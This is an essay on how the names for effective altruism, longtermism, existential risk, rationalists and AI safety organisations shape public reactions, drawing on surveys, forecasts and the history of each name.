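A rough calculation relates these percentages to the averages. Suppose the differences between people's two ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.62 points. An average gap of 1.25 points is then 1.25 / 1.62 = 0.77 standard deviations, and 78 per cent of a bell curve lies below that point. A gap of 0.05 points is 0.03 standard deviations, which gives 51 per cent.

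The British respondents on the whole mildly liked longtermism, giving it an average rating of 4.75, which is above the neutral point. A low probability of superiority against AI safety therefore doesn't mean that people dislike longtermism, and it doesn't measure how strongly they prefer one to the other.

### Could anyone have guessed?

Before publishing the results, Rethink Priorities set up six questions on Manifold, a website where people bet on forecasts. The questions covered only comparisons with statistically significant differences.

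| Question | Bettors' favourite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which would British people like more, effective giving or AI safety? | Effective giving (72%) | AI safety |
| Which would British people like more, effective altruism or global catastrophic risk reduction? | Effective altruism (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| Which would more British people want to learn about, AI safety or pandemic preparedness? | Pandemic preparedness (67%) | AI safety |
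| Which would British people like more, effective giving or pandemic preparedness? | Effective giving (62%) | Pandemic preparedness |
| Which term would Americans like more, "existential security" or "global catastrophic risk reduction"? | Global catastrophic risk reduction (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| Which term would Americans like more, "longtermism" or "existential risk reduction"? | Existential risk reduction (70%) | Existential risk reduction |

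The bettors' favourites won on only two of the six questions. If their percentages had been accurate, about four should have won. The bettors were right on both questions that compared names for the danger. Three of their four mistakes came from overestimating the appeal of effective giving or effective altruism compared with work on preventing disasters. Six questions are too few to prove that the bettors were bad at this, especially as all four mistakes concerned the same British survey. Still, the results give advocates little reason to rely on their own sense of what the public will like.

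### How far to trust the ratings

Rethink Priorities warned readers not to rely too heavily on the pilots. The samples were big enough to detect only fairly large differences. The British study and the American test of names described each idea in only one way, so longtermism might do better with a different description. Having each person rate several items also has the drawback described earlier. The studies measured liking rather than action.

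The team's next published tests, reported in *Framing EA* (Moss, 2025), covered taglines for effective altruism. They replicated the result of one earlier comparison but did not retest the names for the danger. The team had also promised to report what respondents said about the ideas in their own words, and those responses might explain why longtermism did so badly. That report was still a draft in March 2025, according to an update on Manifund.

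Such comments might also show whether people misunderstand "existential". A reader new to the technical term could easily think of existentialist philosophy or a midlife crisis. The pilots offer only indirect evidence. People were more likely to give most of the names, including "existential risk reduction", a neutral rating when they saw them without a description, and the researchers suspected that the meaning wasn't clear. "Effective giving", which is easier to understand, did about as well without a description as with one. But people may also give a neutral rating because they understand the term and don't care.

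Specialists don't use "existential risk" consistently either. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* warned about "concept creep" in a post for people already interested in the subject. American law uses the term to mean extinction alone. Rethink Priorities used the same description for "existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction", so nobody could have learned the difference from it. The studies therefore can't show how people would react to "existential risk" if they understood that it includes a permanent tyranny and excludes a pandemic that kills 800 million.

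### The far future or the next few decades?

Two years before the pilots appeared, advocates had argued in public about whether to begin with the far future or with the danger to people now alive. In *Post 45: Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* (2022), Neel Nanda, who worked on AI safety and didn't consider himself a longtermist, proposed leaving moral philosophy out of introductions to effective altruism. He thought most of the movement's practical conclusions could be justified by claiming only that AI had at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and that biological risks had at least a 0.1 per cent chance. He expected newcomers to find both claims strange, and thought every extra premise would be another point at which to lose them.

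Two months later, the blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case about the label in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022). He cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. If such AI might kill everyone, he argued, people under about 50 had a personal reason to worry, and there was no need to start with their descendants in the year 30,000. Starting there might lead listeners to question whether anyone can predict the effects of an action so far ahead, when they most needed to discuss whether everybody was likely to die soon. Alexander made an exception for philosophers, who he thought should say so if longtermism motivated them.

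Alexander also thought that longtermists and "thoughtful" short-termists would rarely disagree in practice. To find a disagreement, he had to invent a choice between saving a billion people from poverty for certain and having a 1 per cent chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. He assumed that poverty was a tenth as bad as death, so if only people now alive count, each option is worth 100 million lives. If future generations count too, the chance of preventing the war is worth far more. No real charity can offer the first option, so Alexander doubted that the difference would matter.

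The journalist Matthew Yglesias, not part of the movement himself, agreed in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that the name was confusing. He imagined someone working on bed nets who discovered a malaria parasite likely to wipe out humanity within people's lifetimes. That person would need to convince others that the parasite was real, not convert them to the worldview that led to the discovery. Similarly, the controversial claim about AI was that it might soon kill everyone, and hardly anybody would dispute that this would be worth preventing.

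Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, tested whether the case for reducing existential risk holds without counting future generations. For AI, Eli Lifland supposed that spending $100 million a year for 30 years, or $3 billion in total, would cut a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe by one hundredth, to 9.9 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 8 million lives on average, at $375 each. His equivalent figures were $450 for animal welfare (in terms of human lives), $1,000 for biological risks, $1,250 for nuclear war and $4,500 for global health charities. AI had the lowest cost per life, but Lifland thought many of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100.

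Commenters on his post gave two reasons the figures might overstate the value of reducing existential risk. Later donations would probably achieve less than the first billion dollars, and many people now alive will have died of something else before a catastrophe late in the century. On these numbers, someone who cares only about people alive today has good reason to worry about extinction, but it isn't clear that she should make it her top priority.

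Alexander replied that most people wouldn't use such a calculation to choose between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. That is surely true, but it defends the pitch as persuasion more than as an argument about priorities. He added that his own longtermism came down to thinking that human extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths. Lifland wanted advocates to tell people that part of their motivation. He agreed that the word "longtermism" was a problem, because it suggests schemes to influence events centuries away, whereas longtermists mostly care about the lasting effects of events that could happen soon. He recommended introducing the risks first, then explaining that avoiding them could give humanity a long future.

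MacAskill, whose book *What We Owe the Future* was about to bring longtermism to a wide audience, responded to Alexander by suggesting that advocates promote both ideas and see how each caught on. He preferred longtermism because he thought it safer to promote a goal than a means. People who give up meat for their health may just eat less beef and more chicken, which doesn't help if the goal was to spare animals. Similarly, people who had joined because of an imminent threat from AI might drift away if progress slowed. Others might decide that the risk was small compared with what AI could do for them personally, and campaign to speed up its development.

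*We should say more than x risk is high*, a draft replying to Nanda and others, makes a similar argument from the movement's history. If effective altruists had once told newcomers only that some charities were very effective, the movement might have taken much longer to notice existential risk. Nanda had already conceded that a movement built on his pitch might miss the next important cause, but he thought the trade-off was worthwhile. In the comments on the draft, he called longtermism "bad marketing" and needlessly exclusionary.

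Some of this disagreement is about the purpose of the pitch. An organisation recruiting an engineer to work on AI safety needs her to believe that AI is dangerous, but her views on the far future hardly matter. Agreement about the goal matters more to a movement that hopes to last for decades and to change its priorities when the evidence changes.

The disagreement about which idea people would like more is easier to test. MacAskill reported that in earlier message tests by Rethink Priorities, the educated public had reacted similarly well to longtermism and existential risk. As terms for the danger, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" had done a fair amount better than "existential risk". One commenter read the same evidence differently, because two of the three most popular messages stressed risk. One cited the recent pandemic, and the other warned parents about their children's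 or grandchildren's odds of facing a disaster.

The 2024 pilots are evidence against MacAskill's guess that longtermism might be the more popular idea. They also offer little support for Alexander's pitch, since they didn't test the wording that AI might kill "you and everyone you know". The closest wording they tested was the controversial description of AI risk, and controversial descriptions generally made causes less popular. The names that did best were "AI safety" and "global catastrophic risk reduction", which were not the names under debate.

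### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

Most people do not at first share Alexander's intuition that extinction would be "extra bad". The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end humanity's future, but he expected most people to disagree.

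Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this by asking participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills 100 per cent. Despite the title, they studied only extinction. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no deaths and 80 per cent or the one between 80 and 100 per cent. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

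Each participant read one randomly assigned version of the question. One version replaced humans with zebras, and another had the catastrophe make people sterile instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, since humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and have a long future. In the last version, humanity would have a very long future, better than today "in every conceivable way", if it survived. The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

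| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Long and excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

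The British sample had 1,251 people and the American sample had 855, so most of these differences are unlikely to be due to chance, although the American result for sterility could be. The last column is less precise because it comes from only 71 people, whom the researchers recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups.

Not all of these are effects of wording. People who are told that the future will be wonderful have learned something relevant, and can reasonably conclude that losing it would be worse. The zebra version changes the victims. Only the reminder is close to a pure change of emphasis, because participants could have worked out that humanity might rebuild only if some people survived. Yet in both countries it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. The Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), an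 article about the research, suggests that people's views may be "relatively unstable", partly because the questions are hard and most people have hardly thought about them.

People who hear only that everyone might die will mostly think about the deaths, and by that measure a disaster that kills 80 per cent of people is nearly as bad as extinction. This message may be enough to make them worry about AI. But an advocate who wants them to care specifically about extinction probably has to mention the future, whether or not she uses the word "longtermism".

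People's priorities may be harder to shift than their views about badness. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 63 per cent of 185 Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. But when 251 Americans in another survey ranked it alongside seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People seem to consider extinction risk much more important when asked about it alone than when comparing it with familiar problems.

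In the first of those surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5 per cent, but the median respondent said it would have to be 30 per cent for extinction to be the top priority. Nanda's 1 per cent might therefore strike many people as a reason *not* to put AI first. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, the researchers lowered this threshold by having some participants first consider a risk to a city of a million people, which made the far greater stakes of extinction more obvious. The median threshold was 9.5 per cent in that group and 20 per cent in the other, but the two groups gave extinction about the same priority relative to other issues. Training people for 10 to 15 minutes to multiply probabilities by consequences didn't raise its priority either.

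Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction in general and recommended that future studies compare this with naming a single cause. That comparison would be closer to the choice between "existential risk" and "AI risk". When they asked why extinction would be bad, the reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. A longtermist might give the first two reasons, so people who are lukewarm about "longtermism" may still share some of the concerns behind it.

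## Names for the people: effective altruists and rationalists

"Global catastrophic risk" is a name for an event, so nobody is likely to take it personally. "Effective altruist" and "rationalist" are names for people, and both come from words of praise. The usual complaint about them amounts to an argument with four steps:

1. It is good to be effective, altruistic or rational.
2. People who call themselves effective altruists or rationalists are saying that they have these qualities.
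3. Listeners conclude that the speaker thinks everyone else lacks them.
4. Listeners resent this, and think worse of the group and its ideas.

Few people would deny that effectiveness, altruism and rationality are good qualities, but people differ in how attractive they find them. One person discussing the history of effective altruism's name thought "rational" was a little dry and likely to put off religious people.

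Whether the names are boasts is less clear. Words ending in "-ist", such as "theist", often refer to people who believe in something. A rationalist could likewise be just someone in favour of reason, which is what the philosopher Bertrand Russell meant when he called himself one. "Effective altruist" is harder to excuse, because an altruist acts unselfishly rather than just approving of unselfishness, and "effective" adds that the effort works. "I'm part of the effective altruism community" sounds more modest, because people can join a community without living up to its ideals.

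A group's name probably makes more listeners feel excluded when more of them think they already have the quality it describes. The word "guitarist" doesn't offend people who can't play the guitar, since most of them never thought they should. But a reply to *"Aspiring Rationalist" Considered Harmful*, a post about what rationalists should call themselves, points out that just about everybody wants to be rational, and surely just about everybody wants to do good too. When a group names itself after something nearly everyone tries to do, outsiders may well take the name to imply that they are failing at it.

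Knowing whether anyone resents these names requires evidence of how people react to them, beyond analysis of the words themselves. There are some surveys on "effective altruism" but only anecdotes about "rationalist."

### How effective altruism got its name

In 2011 the people running Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours had no good word for someone who tries to do as much good as possible. They jokingly used "super-hardcore do-gooder". In October William MacAskill emailed colleagues to complain that the lack of a name had been a real obstacle, and that the current term, "do-gooder", "sucks". They also needed a name for the single charity they wanted to register the two organisations as, so that they could pay staff. Its working title was the High Impact Alliance.

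After brainstorming, the organisers drew up a three-part shortlist from which voters could put together a name. The first part had words for the ethical side, including "altruist", "do-gooder", "utilitarian", "philanthropist" and the invented "benetarian". The second had words for doing good well, such as "hardcore", "rational", "optimal", "evidence-based" and "effective". The third had words for an organisation, such as "alliance", "centre" and "institute". To avoid favouring any candidate, the organiser of the vote made up the example "Good Maximisation Group" from words nobody had suggested.

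MacAskill pushed for "effective altruism". Michelle Hutchinson of Giving What We Can preferred "rational altruism", and people from another organisation, Leverage, preferred "strategic altruism". Nobody felt very strongly about it. The full names suggested included the Federation for Effective Altruism Research (FEAR). In the vote on 5 December, "Centre for Effective Altruism" won by a clear margin over the runner-up, the Institute for the Development of Effective Altruism (IDEA).

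Most of the words for doing good well were compliments, so almost any name the voters chose could have been called boastful. They also had little reason to worry about how the name would sound to the public. MacAskill later recalled that they had meant the Centre to be only a legal entity, with no public presence. He had thought "effective altruism" too abstract to catch on, and later admitted that the colleagues who disagreed had been right.

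Other names stayed in use for a while. *A Name for a Movement?* (March 2012), by Jeff Kaufman, an early supporter, listed seven besides "effective altruism", including "smart giving", "optimal philanthropy" and "efficient charity". Kaufman leaned towards "smart giving" or "effective giving". GiveWell used "rational altruism" for a time before switching. By February 2013, Kaufman noted that the community seemed to have settled on "effective altruism", and a TED talk by the philosopher Peter Singer helped to establish the term that spring. Kaufman's choice might not have made much difference to the public, since people in the British study described earlier who read descriptions of effective altruism and effective giving rated them similarly. But "giving" would have left out careers, and the organisers had wanted a new name partly because they were no longer concerned only with charity.

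The phrase is older than the vote. In January 2003 someone wrote a page called "EffectiveAltruism" for the wiki of SL4, an online group interested in future technology. The page argued that giving $1,000 to an AIDS foundation was good but that other uses of the money might achieve more. The best uses it named were efforts to bring about the Singularity, the hoped-for arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Overcoming Bias that anyone who wanted to be "an effective altruist" had to think with the part of the brain that handles "unexciting inky zeroes on paper". Some people suspect that the Oxford group got the phrase from him without remembering it. Yudkowsky said he was proud of having used it, but that calling him its inventor might give him too much credit, since there are only so many things to call the idea.

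### The dispute of 2021

Ten years after the vote, the head of EA Funds, which distributes donors' money, argued on the movement's forum that the name was holding it back. He admitted that he was relying on intuition and anecdotes, and said he would trust a well-run survey more.

His main complaint was that the name sounded arrogant. His parents and some of his friends disliked hearing people call themselves altruists, but he didn't think names like "environmentalist" and "feminist" had this problem. During a ballot initiative in Zurich, city officials asked him, unprompted, why he considered them ineffective. Other professionals had made sarcastic remarks about "the effective ones".

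The officials' reactions show that some listeners take the name as a judgment on themselves. These officials may have been more likely to do so than a student choosing a charity, because their job is to get results and a group that calls itself effective may seem to be questioning their competence.

His other main complaint was that "effective altruist" sounded like a strong identity. It suggested a moral commitment, a set of ideas and membership of a community all at once, which made it hard for people to agree with the ideas without joining. At a meeting of the movement's leading figures in 2019, about half said that they didn't identify as effective altruists, even though many called themselves feminists, utilitarians or atheists. He didn't think the wording was everyone's main reason. He also had some smaller objections. Many people don't know the word "altruism", the phrase is awkward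 in other languages, and what the movement cares about is *cost*-effectiveness. (A programme can be effective and still far too expensive.)

One alternative he mentioned was "global priorities", though he said he had spent about three minutes thinking of names. A supporter of the idea liked it because it sounded less self-congratulatory and emphasized the world's problems instead of the virtues of the people solving them. The supporter said that Oxford's Global Priorities Institute was originally going to be called the "EA Institute", but its founders needed a more academically respectable name. He also said that everyone in the discussion had joined despite the name, so they would probably underestimate how many people it had put off. That seems right, and it is a good reason to distrust any vote on the name among members, including the one in 2011.

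Defenders of the old name answered that "global priorities" was no more modest, since students who held a "global priorities" conference would sound as though they thought they were in charge of the world. They also argued that people would be just as annoyed to hear that their cause was not a priority as to hear that it was not effective. Finally, they said that "effective altruism" suggests acting on your conclusions about what to do, as well as reaching them, which "global priorities" does not.

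Another opponent had considered the same name in 2015, while working for the Centre for Effective Altruism in the United States. He feared that it would attract people who wanted power and status. In his experience, university events with similar names were full of them, but "effective altruism" was odd enough not to interest them. A supporter of the new name replied that the movement was already involved in politics and power, whatever its name, and would benefit from members who understood them.

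The defenders' reply about arrogance was a fair objection to this particular alternative, but it didn't answer the original complaint, since a third name could avoid the fault. The worry about power is more interesting because it implies that a name could attract more people and still make the movement worse. But nobody had data on who would join under either name. The defenders' other argument, that renaming a whole movement is expensive, applies to any replacement.

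### What newcomers hear

The closest thing to data in the 2021 discussion was a small test that someone at the Centre for Effective Altruism had run with help from Rethink Priorities. They had asked US college students for their first impression of the words "effective altruism". Students who had never heard the term rated it above 4 out of 5 on average, as she remembered it. Their comments suggested that they associated effectiveness with doing things well and altruism with kindness. There were a few criticisms, but fewer than the Centre had expected.

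This is evidence against the idea that most people resent the name. But the test didn't include any other names, so a better one might have scored higher, and college students may react differently from professionals like the officials in Zurich. The students were also judging a phrase on a screen, whereas the complaint is about people who apply it to themselves. Someone could like the idea of effective altruism and still dislike hearing a person say "I'm an effective altruist." To test that, researchers could vary how a speaker introduces herself and ask listeners what they think of her.

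Another advantage of the name is that its meaning is easy to work out. When Rethink Priorities surveyed 6,130 Americans in April 2022, many of those asked to explain effective altruism gave a fairly accurate definition just from knowing the two words, and some said they were guessing. This only partly answers the objection that people don't know the word "altruism", because Rethink Priorities asked only people who had picked the term from a list, and those who didn't recognise the word may not have picked it.

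Rethink Priorities later tested taglines the Centre was considering. In the first survey, 1,453 American adults rated each tagline from 1 to 5 on how much it made them want to learn more about effective altruism, and on how much it sounded like something they would support. Taglines containing "doing good better", or a variant, consistently scored lower on both. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and the taglines differed in other ways too.

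They therefore ran a second survey of 1,006 people, using pairs of taglines that differed in only one phrase. One pair began "An evidence based way to" and ended with either "do the most good" or "do good better". The other pair described "a framework" for one or the other. In both pairs, "the most good" scored clearly higher on interest and support. The effect didn't differ significantly by age, sex or student status.

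*Doing Good Better* is also the title of a book by MacAskill, though the researchers said they weren't making any strong claim about what he should have called it. One reader of the results suggested that the phrase makes people think of the good they already do and implies that it isn't good enough, while "the most good" makes them imagine something new. If so, people were reacting much as the Zurich officials did. But the reader came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and "the most good" could just as easily imply that everyone else is doing less. People may just find "good better" clumsy.

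The first survey also compared nouns in the sentence "Effective altruism is a [noun] dedicated to doing the most good". "Philosophy" and "movement" made people slightly more curious than alternatives such as "project" and "research field". The 2021 critic had worried that the name sounded too much like a social movement and too little like a research or policy project. Sounding like a movement doesn't seem to be a drawback with the general public, though the people he most wanted to attract may react differently.

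### How many people know the name

In 2023 the pollster YouGov reported that 22 per cent of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* argues that this figure is almost certainly too high, because people claim to know the term when they don't. Rethink Priorities had found a similar figure in 2022 before checking whether people could explain the term. The table shows how much such checks change the figure.

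| Survey of US adults | Say they have heard of it | Pass a looser check | Pass a stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July to September 2024 | 12% | 2% | under 1% |
| February to April 2025 | 12% | 1 to 2% | about 1% |

Even the stricter figures are probably too high. The 2022 survey also asked about "gastronomic realism", an obscure term from philosophy. In the whole sample, 2.8 per cent said they had heard of it, compared with 10.4 per cent of those who passed the stricter check for effective altruism. The researchers suspected some people had looked up a definition online before writing their answers.

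FTX collapsed in November 2022, between the first two surveys in the table. The numbers fell between those surveys, which suggests that the scandal did not make effective altruism famous. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that people forgot about it, because when so few people pass, small changes in how researchers judge the answers can affect the results a lot. The researchers described the 2022 and 2023 results as roughly in line with each other.

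So about 98 or 99 Americans in 100 don't know "effective altruism" as the name of a movement. Those who do differ from the general public. In 2022, 11.7 per cent of people with graduate degrees passed the looser check, compared with 3.7 per cent of people who had only finished high school. In 2025, Rethink Priorities found that men were two to three times as likely as women to know the term, and that awareness rose with income. The movement has mostly recruited these kinds of people, so its reputation among them matters more than the national average would suggest.

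### What FTX did to the name

By June 2023 there were several surveys from before and after FTX's collapse. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* combined them and concluded that, overall, the collapse hadn't affected people's feelings about effective altruism very much. For example, between November 2022 and February 2023, researchers asked university students what they thought effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. Of the 233 who had come across it, only 13 mentioned FTX or Sam Bankman-Fried.

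Those questions could easily have missed some of the damage. A student who had come to dislike the movement because of FTX would have no particular reason to say so when asked for a definition. One commenter suggested asking people whether they had any concerns about effective altruism.

Among members of the public who knew of the movement, attitudes after FTX's collapse were still positive and may have improved. They were about 1.5 standard deviations lower among people who had also heard of FTX. That would be a huge difference, but very few people had heard of both, so the estimate is highly uncertain. Like the similar comparison from 2025, it also can't show that FTX caused the difference.

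The effect on the movement's own members was clearer. In a survey in December 2022, their satisfaction with effective altruism was around 7.5 out of 10, half a point to one point lower than before the crisis. Even a drop of this size is notable, because people who are really dissatisfied tend to leave, so scores rarely go very low. Among 951 members who gave ratings for both before and after the crisis, 43 per cent had become less satisfied, 53 per cent hadn't changed and 4 per cent had become more satisfied. The probability of superiority, the measure used earlier to compare AI safety with longtermism, is 42.7 + (53.2 / 2) = 69.3 per cent. This means that if members had to say whether they were more satisfied before or after, about 69 per cent would probably choose before. More than 30 per cent said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leaders.

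The damage was therefore greatest among people who already knew the name well. There is less data on civil servants, AI researchers and others who know of the movement but don't belong to it. The June 2023 summary mentions claims that people who work in policy were unusually alarmed, but it has no survey of them.

The FTX scandal is fading from memory. The share of Americans who said they had heard of FTX fell from 19 per cent in the 2024 survey to 16 per cent in 2025. Among people who clearly knew what effective altruism was, *Pulse 2024* found 51 per cent positive and 38 per cent negative. In 2025 at least 65 per cent were positive and no more than 28 per cent negative. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change, and the apparent improvement could easily be chance because only about 1 per cent of the sample was in this group.

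Among people who had never heard of the movement, the share who reacted positively to a short description of it fell from 64 per cent in 2024 to 57 per cent in 2025, with the largest falls among Republicans, older people and those with less education. FTX probably doesn't explain the change, since fewer people had heard of FTX by then. All of these surveys came before the political attacks on effective altruism in 2026.

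People also have a reason to avoid a name with a damaged reputation, even if they keep the ideas. According to the Wikipedia article *Rationalist community*, people who don't fully share the community's views often describe themselves as "EA-adjacent" or "rationalist-adjacent". These labels let them acknowledge their ties to the community without having to defend everything about it.

### What "rationalist" means

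"Rationalist" already had a meaning in philosophy when Yudkowsky's readers adopted it. Rationalists such as Descartes held that people can learn important truths about the world by reason alone, while their opponents, the empiricists, held that such knowledge comes from experience. The LessWrong community is closer to the empiricists on this question. It puts great weight on evidence and especially favors Bayesian inference, a mathematical method for revising beliefs as evidence comes in. A philosophy student who hears the name could therefore misunderstand what the community believes.

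The word "rationalist" also has the everyday sense of someone who favours reason. Some writers try to keep the meanings apart with a capital letter, which helps somewhat in print but not in conversation. In *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults*, Read uses "Rationalist" for the community and its school of thought. *Distancing EA from rationality is foolish* similarly distinguishes the Rationalist community, with its own jokes and customs, from "small r" rationality, the use of reason and evidence to reach conclusions. It warns effective altruists who want to keep their distance to be clear about which of the two they are rejecting.

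Yudkowsky seems to have started with the everyday sense of "rationalist", in essays about how to become a better one. As a social group formed around the essays, the word became its name. It now applies to someone who goes to the group's parties but reasons badly, and not to a careful scientist who has never heard of LessWrong.

Members were uneasy about the word "rationalist" early on. *What's in a name?*, a LessWrong thread about what they should call themselves, raised the concern that it might presume "we are something we are not". "Aspiring rationalist" avoided that problem but was awkward in conversation. A word unique to the site might cut its members off from everyone else. "Less Wrong reader" was accurate but left out what the readers were trying to become. People have since proposed "Bayesian rationalist", "epistemologist" and, not very seriously, "rationalescent", on the model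 of "adolescent".

Some people supported "aspiring rationalist" as a more honest name because it admits that the speaker isn't there yet. The main objection was that a rationalist is already someone who aspires to be rational, so "aspiring" is redundant. A related objection was that guitarists don't call themselves aspiring guitarists, however badly they play. But you can tell whether somebody plays the guitar, while nearly everyone tries to think rationally now and then. It is therefore unclear what would make someone not a rationalist, a problem raised in the reply to *"Aspiring Rationalist" Considered Harmful*.

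*I am a rationalist* defends the word "rationalist" on practical grounds. The word conveys a lot that would otherwise take a long time to explain. The post also argues that outsiders are unlikely ever to adopt "aspiring rationalist", because members would have to refuse the shorter name and correct people every time, which would be very annoying. This seems a strong argument, since other people will shorten a long name, and they would drop "aspiring" first.

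One observer who had watched the community for years thought outsiders hear "rationalist" as a claim to an implausible achievement, which sounds to them like dishonest boasting at best and self-delusion at worst. But he struggled to find a better name for the group when talking to other people, and considered "Eliezer's cult" needlessly rude.

That is one man's impression, and nobody seems to have published a survey of how the public reacts to "rationalist" as the community's name. The 2025 Rethink Priorities survey reported on effective altruism, effective giving and longtermism, but not on "rationalist". Students rated "effective altruism" well, but that is only weak evidence that the public would also like "rationalist". Both names sound like praise, but "altruism" suggests kindness, and people may resent a claim to be kind less than a claim to be rational.

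### The Zizians

On 20 January 2025, a US Border Patrol agent died in a shootout during a traffic stop in Vermont. WHYY's *A Vermont border agent's death was the latest violence*, an Associated Press report from the following month, says the authorities linked the two people in the car to a small group around a blogger known as Ziz. The authorities also linked the group to earlier deaths in California and Pennsylvania, bringing the total to six. Two of the dead were associates of the group. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) reported that seven people were contesting charges in three states.

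Ziz took part in the rationalist community in the San Francisco Bay Area and attended events run by the Center for Applied Rationality, but later turned against it. In November 2019 a masked group blocked the exits of a retreat centre where the organisation was holding an event and handed out fliers attacking it. Police arrested Ziz and several others. When the deaths began three years later, the Zizians and the main rationalist organisations had been enemies for some time.

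Writers differ in whether and how they link the Zizians to rationalism. Within two weeks of the shootout, Read was calling them a "transcontinental Rationalist cult", although he added that rationalism doesn't necessarily lead its followers into violence. In August, the Associated Press (2025) described them as "a cultlike group of radical computer scientists" interested in veganism, gender identity and AI, without using the word "rationalist". Leslie's *Rationalist Cults of Silicon Valley* (2025), published the same month, despite its headline called rationalism an admirable project in many ways. SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) expressed surprise that a *New York Times* profile of the rationalists never mentioned the Zizians.

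The association has lasted. *Zizians* (Kay, 2026), a November 2026 review in the magazine Quillette of a new book on the group, has "Rationalist Death Cult" in its full title. The summary below the title puts "rationalist" in quotation marks, as if to question whether the word fits. These are only examples, and nobody appears to have counted how often news reports used the word.

Small grammatical choices can also affect how closely a group seems connected to the rationalist community. In March 2026, the Wikipedia article *Zizians* opened by calling them "an informal group of rationalists". A LessWrong commenter had objected to a similar sentence, which listed anarchism and veganism as the group's beliefs but said its members *were* rationalists, in the present tense and with a link to the article on the community. He thought it would be equally valid to call them a group of anarchist vegans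 who had met while they were part of the rationalist community. Both descriptions are defensible, so choosing between them is a case of emphasis framing.

Other people popularised the name "Zizians". The Associated Press reported that members used it for themselves, but the Wikipedia article says they don't use it or consider themselves a group. The name was useful to rationalists, some of whom had set up a website under it after the 2019 protest to warn people about Ziz. It also let reporters write about the killings without mentioning rationalists.

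A different name would probably not have kept the rationalists out of the story. Reporters could have written about a "LessWrong cult" instead, and the connection did not depend only on the name, since Ziz had found followers in the community. Read argues that the community attracts people who are easy to recruit, because they doubt themselves, want to improve and feel obliged to take a clever argument seriously even when the conclusion sounds mad. He points to other groups with similar problems, as does Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, written by a rationalist who considers the community as a whole "remarkably functional". Some journalists also reported the rationalists' side. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that most articles about the Zizians' beliefs relied heavily on interviews with rationalists and described the conflict between the two groups at length.

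Still, the name may have made the headlines more tempting, because "rationalist death cult" sounds like a contradiction, but this is a guess. Without surveys from before and after January 2025, nobody can say whether the coverage changed what people think of rationalists, or whether most readers had ever heard of them.

It did expose a practical weakness of the label. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that everyone understands the difference between a professor at a university, a student there and a homeless man who sometimes sleeps on a bench outside. If one of them commits a crime, the university can check its records and say whether the person was a professor, a student or neither. Rationalists have no membership list, so they have no generally accepted way to show that Ziz wasn't one of them.

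## Names for organisations and for the field of AI safety

An organisation can readily change its own name, whereas nobody has the authority to rename the rationalists. Several organisations concerned with existential risk have renamed themselves, and most have explained why. Much of the debate has been about how descriptive a name should be.

People can learn what an organisation fears or wants from a descriptive name, but very little from a general one. Anyone worried about asteroids could find a charity called Stop Killer Asteroids and remember what it does. But an astronomer who thinks the danger is exaggerated might not want the name on her CV, and the name would be wrong if the charity also started preparing for volcanic eruptions. A charity called the Lakeside Institute would have neither problem, but its staff would have to explain to everybody what they do.

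A commenter on *Three common mistakes when naming an org or project*, a post for effective altruists, defended vague names because they make it easier for an organisation to change its strategy. The commenter thought the good an organisation does depends more on its strategy than on whether people remember what it does, and added that people had criticised both Open Philanthropy and OpenAI for being less open than their names suggested. The case for vague names seems stronger for a research institute with a few large donors than for a campaign, which needs the public to know what it wants.

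### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. They used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. But in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, and most people came to associate the word with his idea that technological change keeps accelerating. Kurzweil also led the effort to found Singularity University, which opened in 2008 to teach people about new technology.

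*The Singularity Wars*, an account by a supporter of the institute, concluded that the two organisations shared almost nothing except the word "Singularity". Kurzweil added to the confusion by serving on the institute's board for a few years, though someone who had looked at the minutes thought that for most of that time he hadn't known he was on it.

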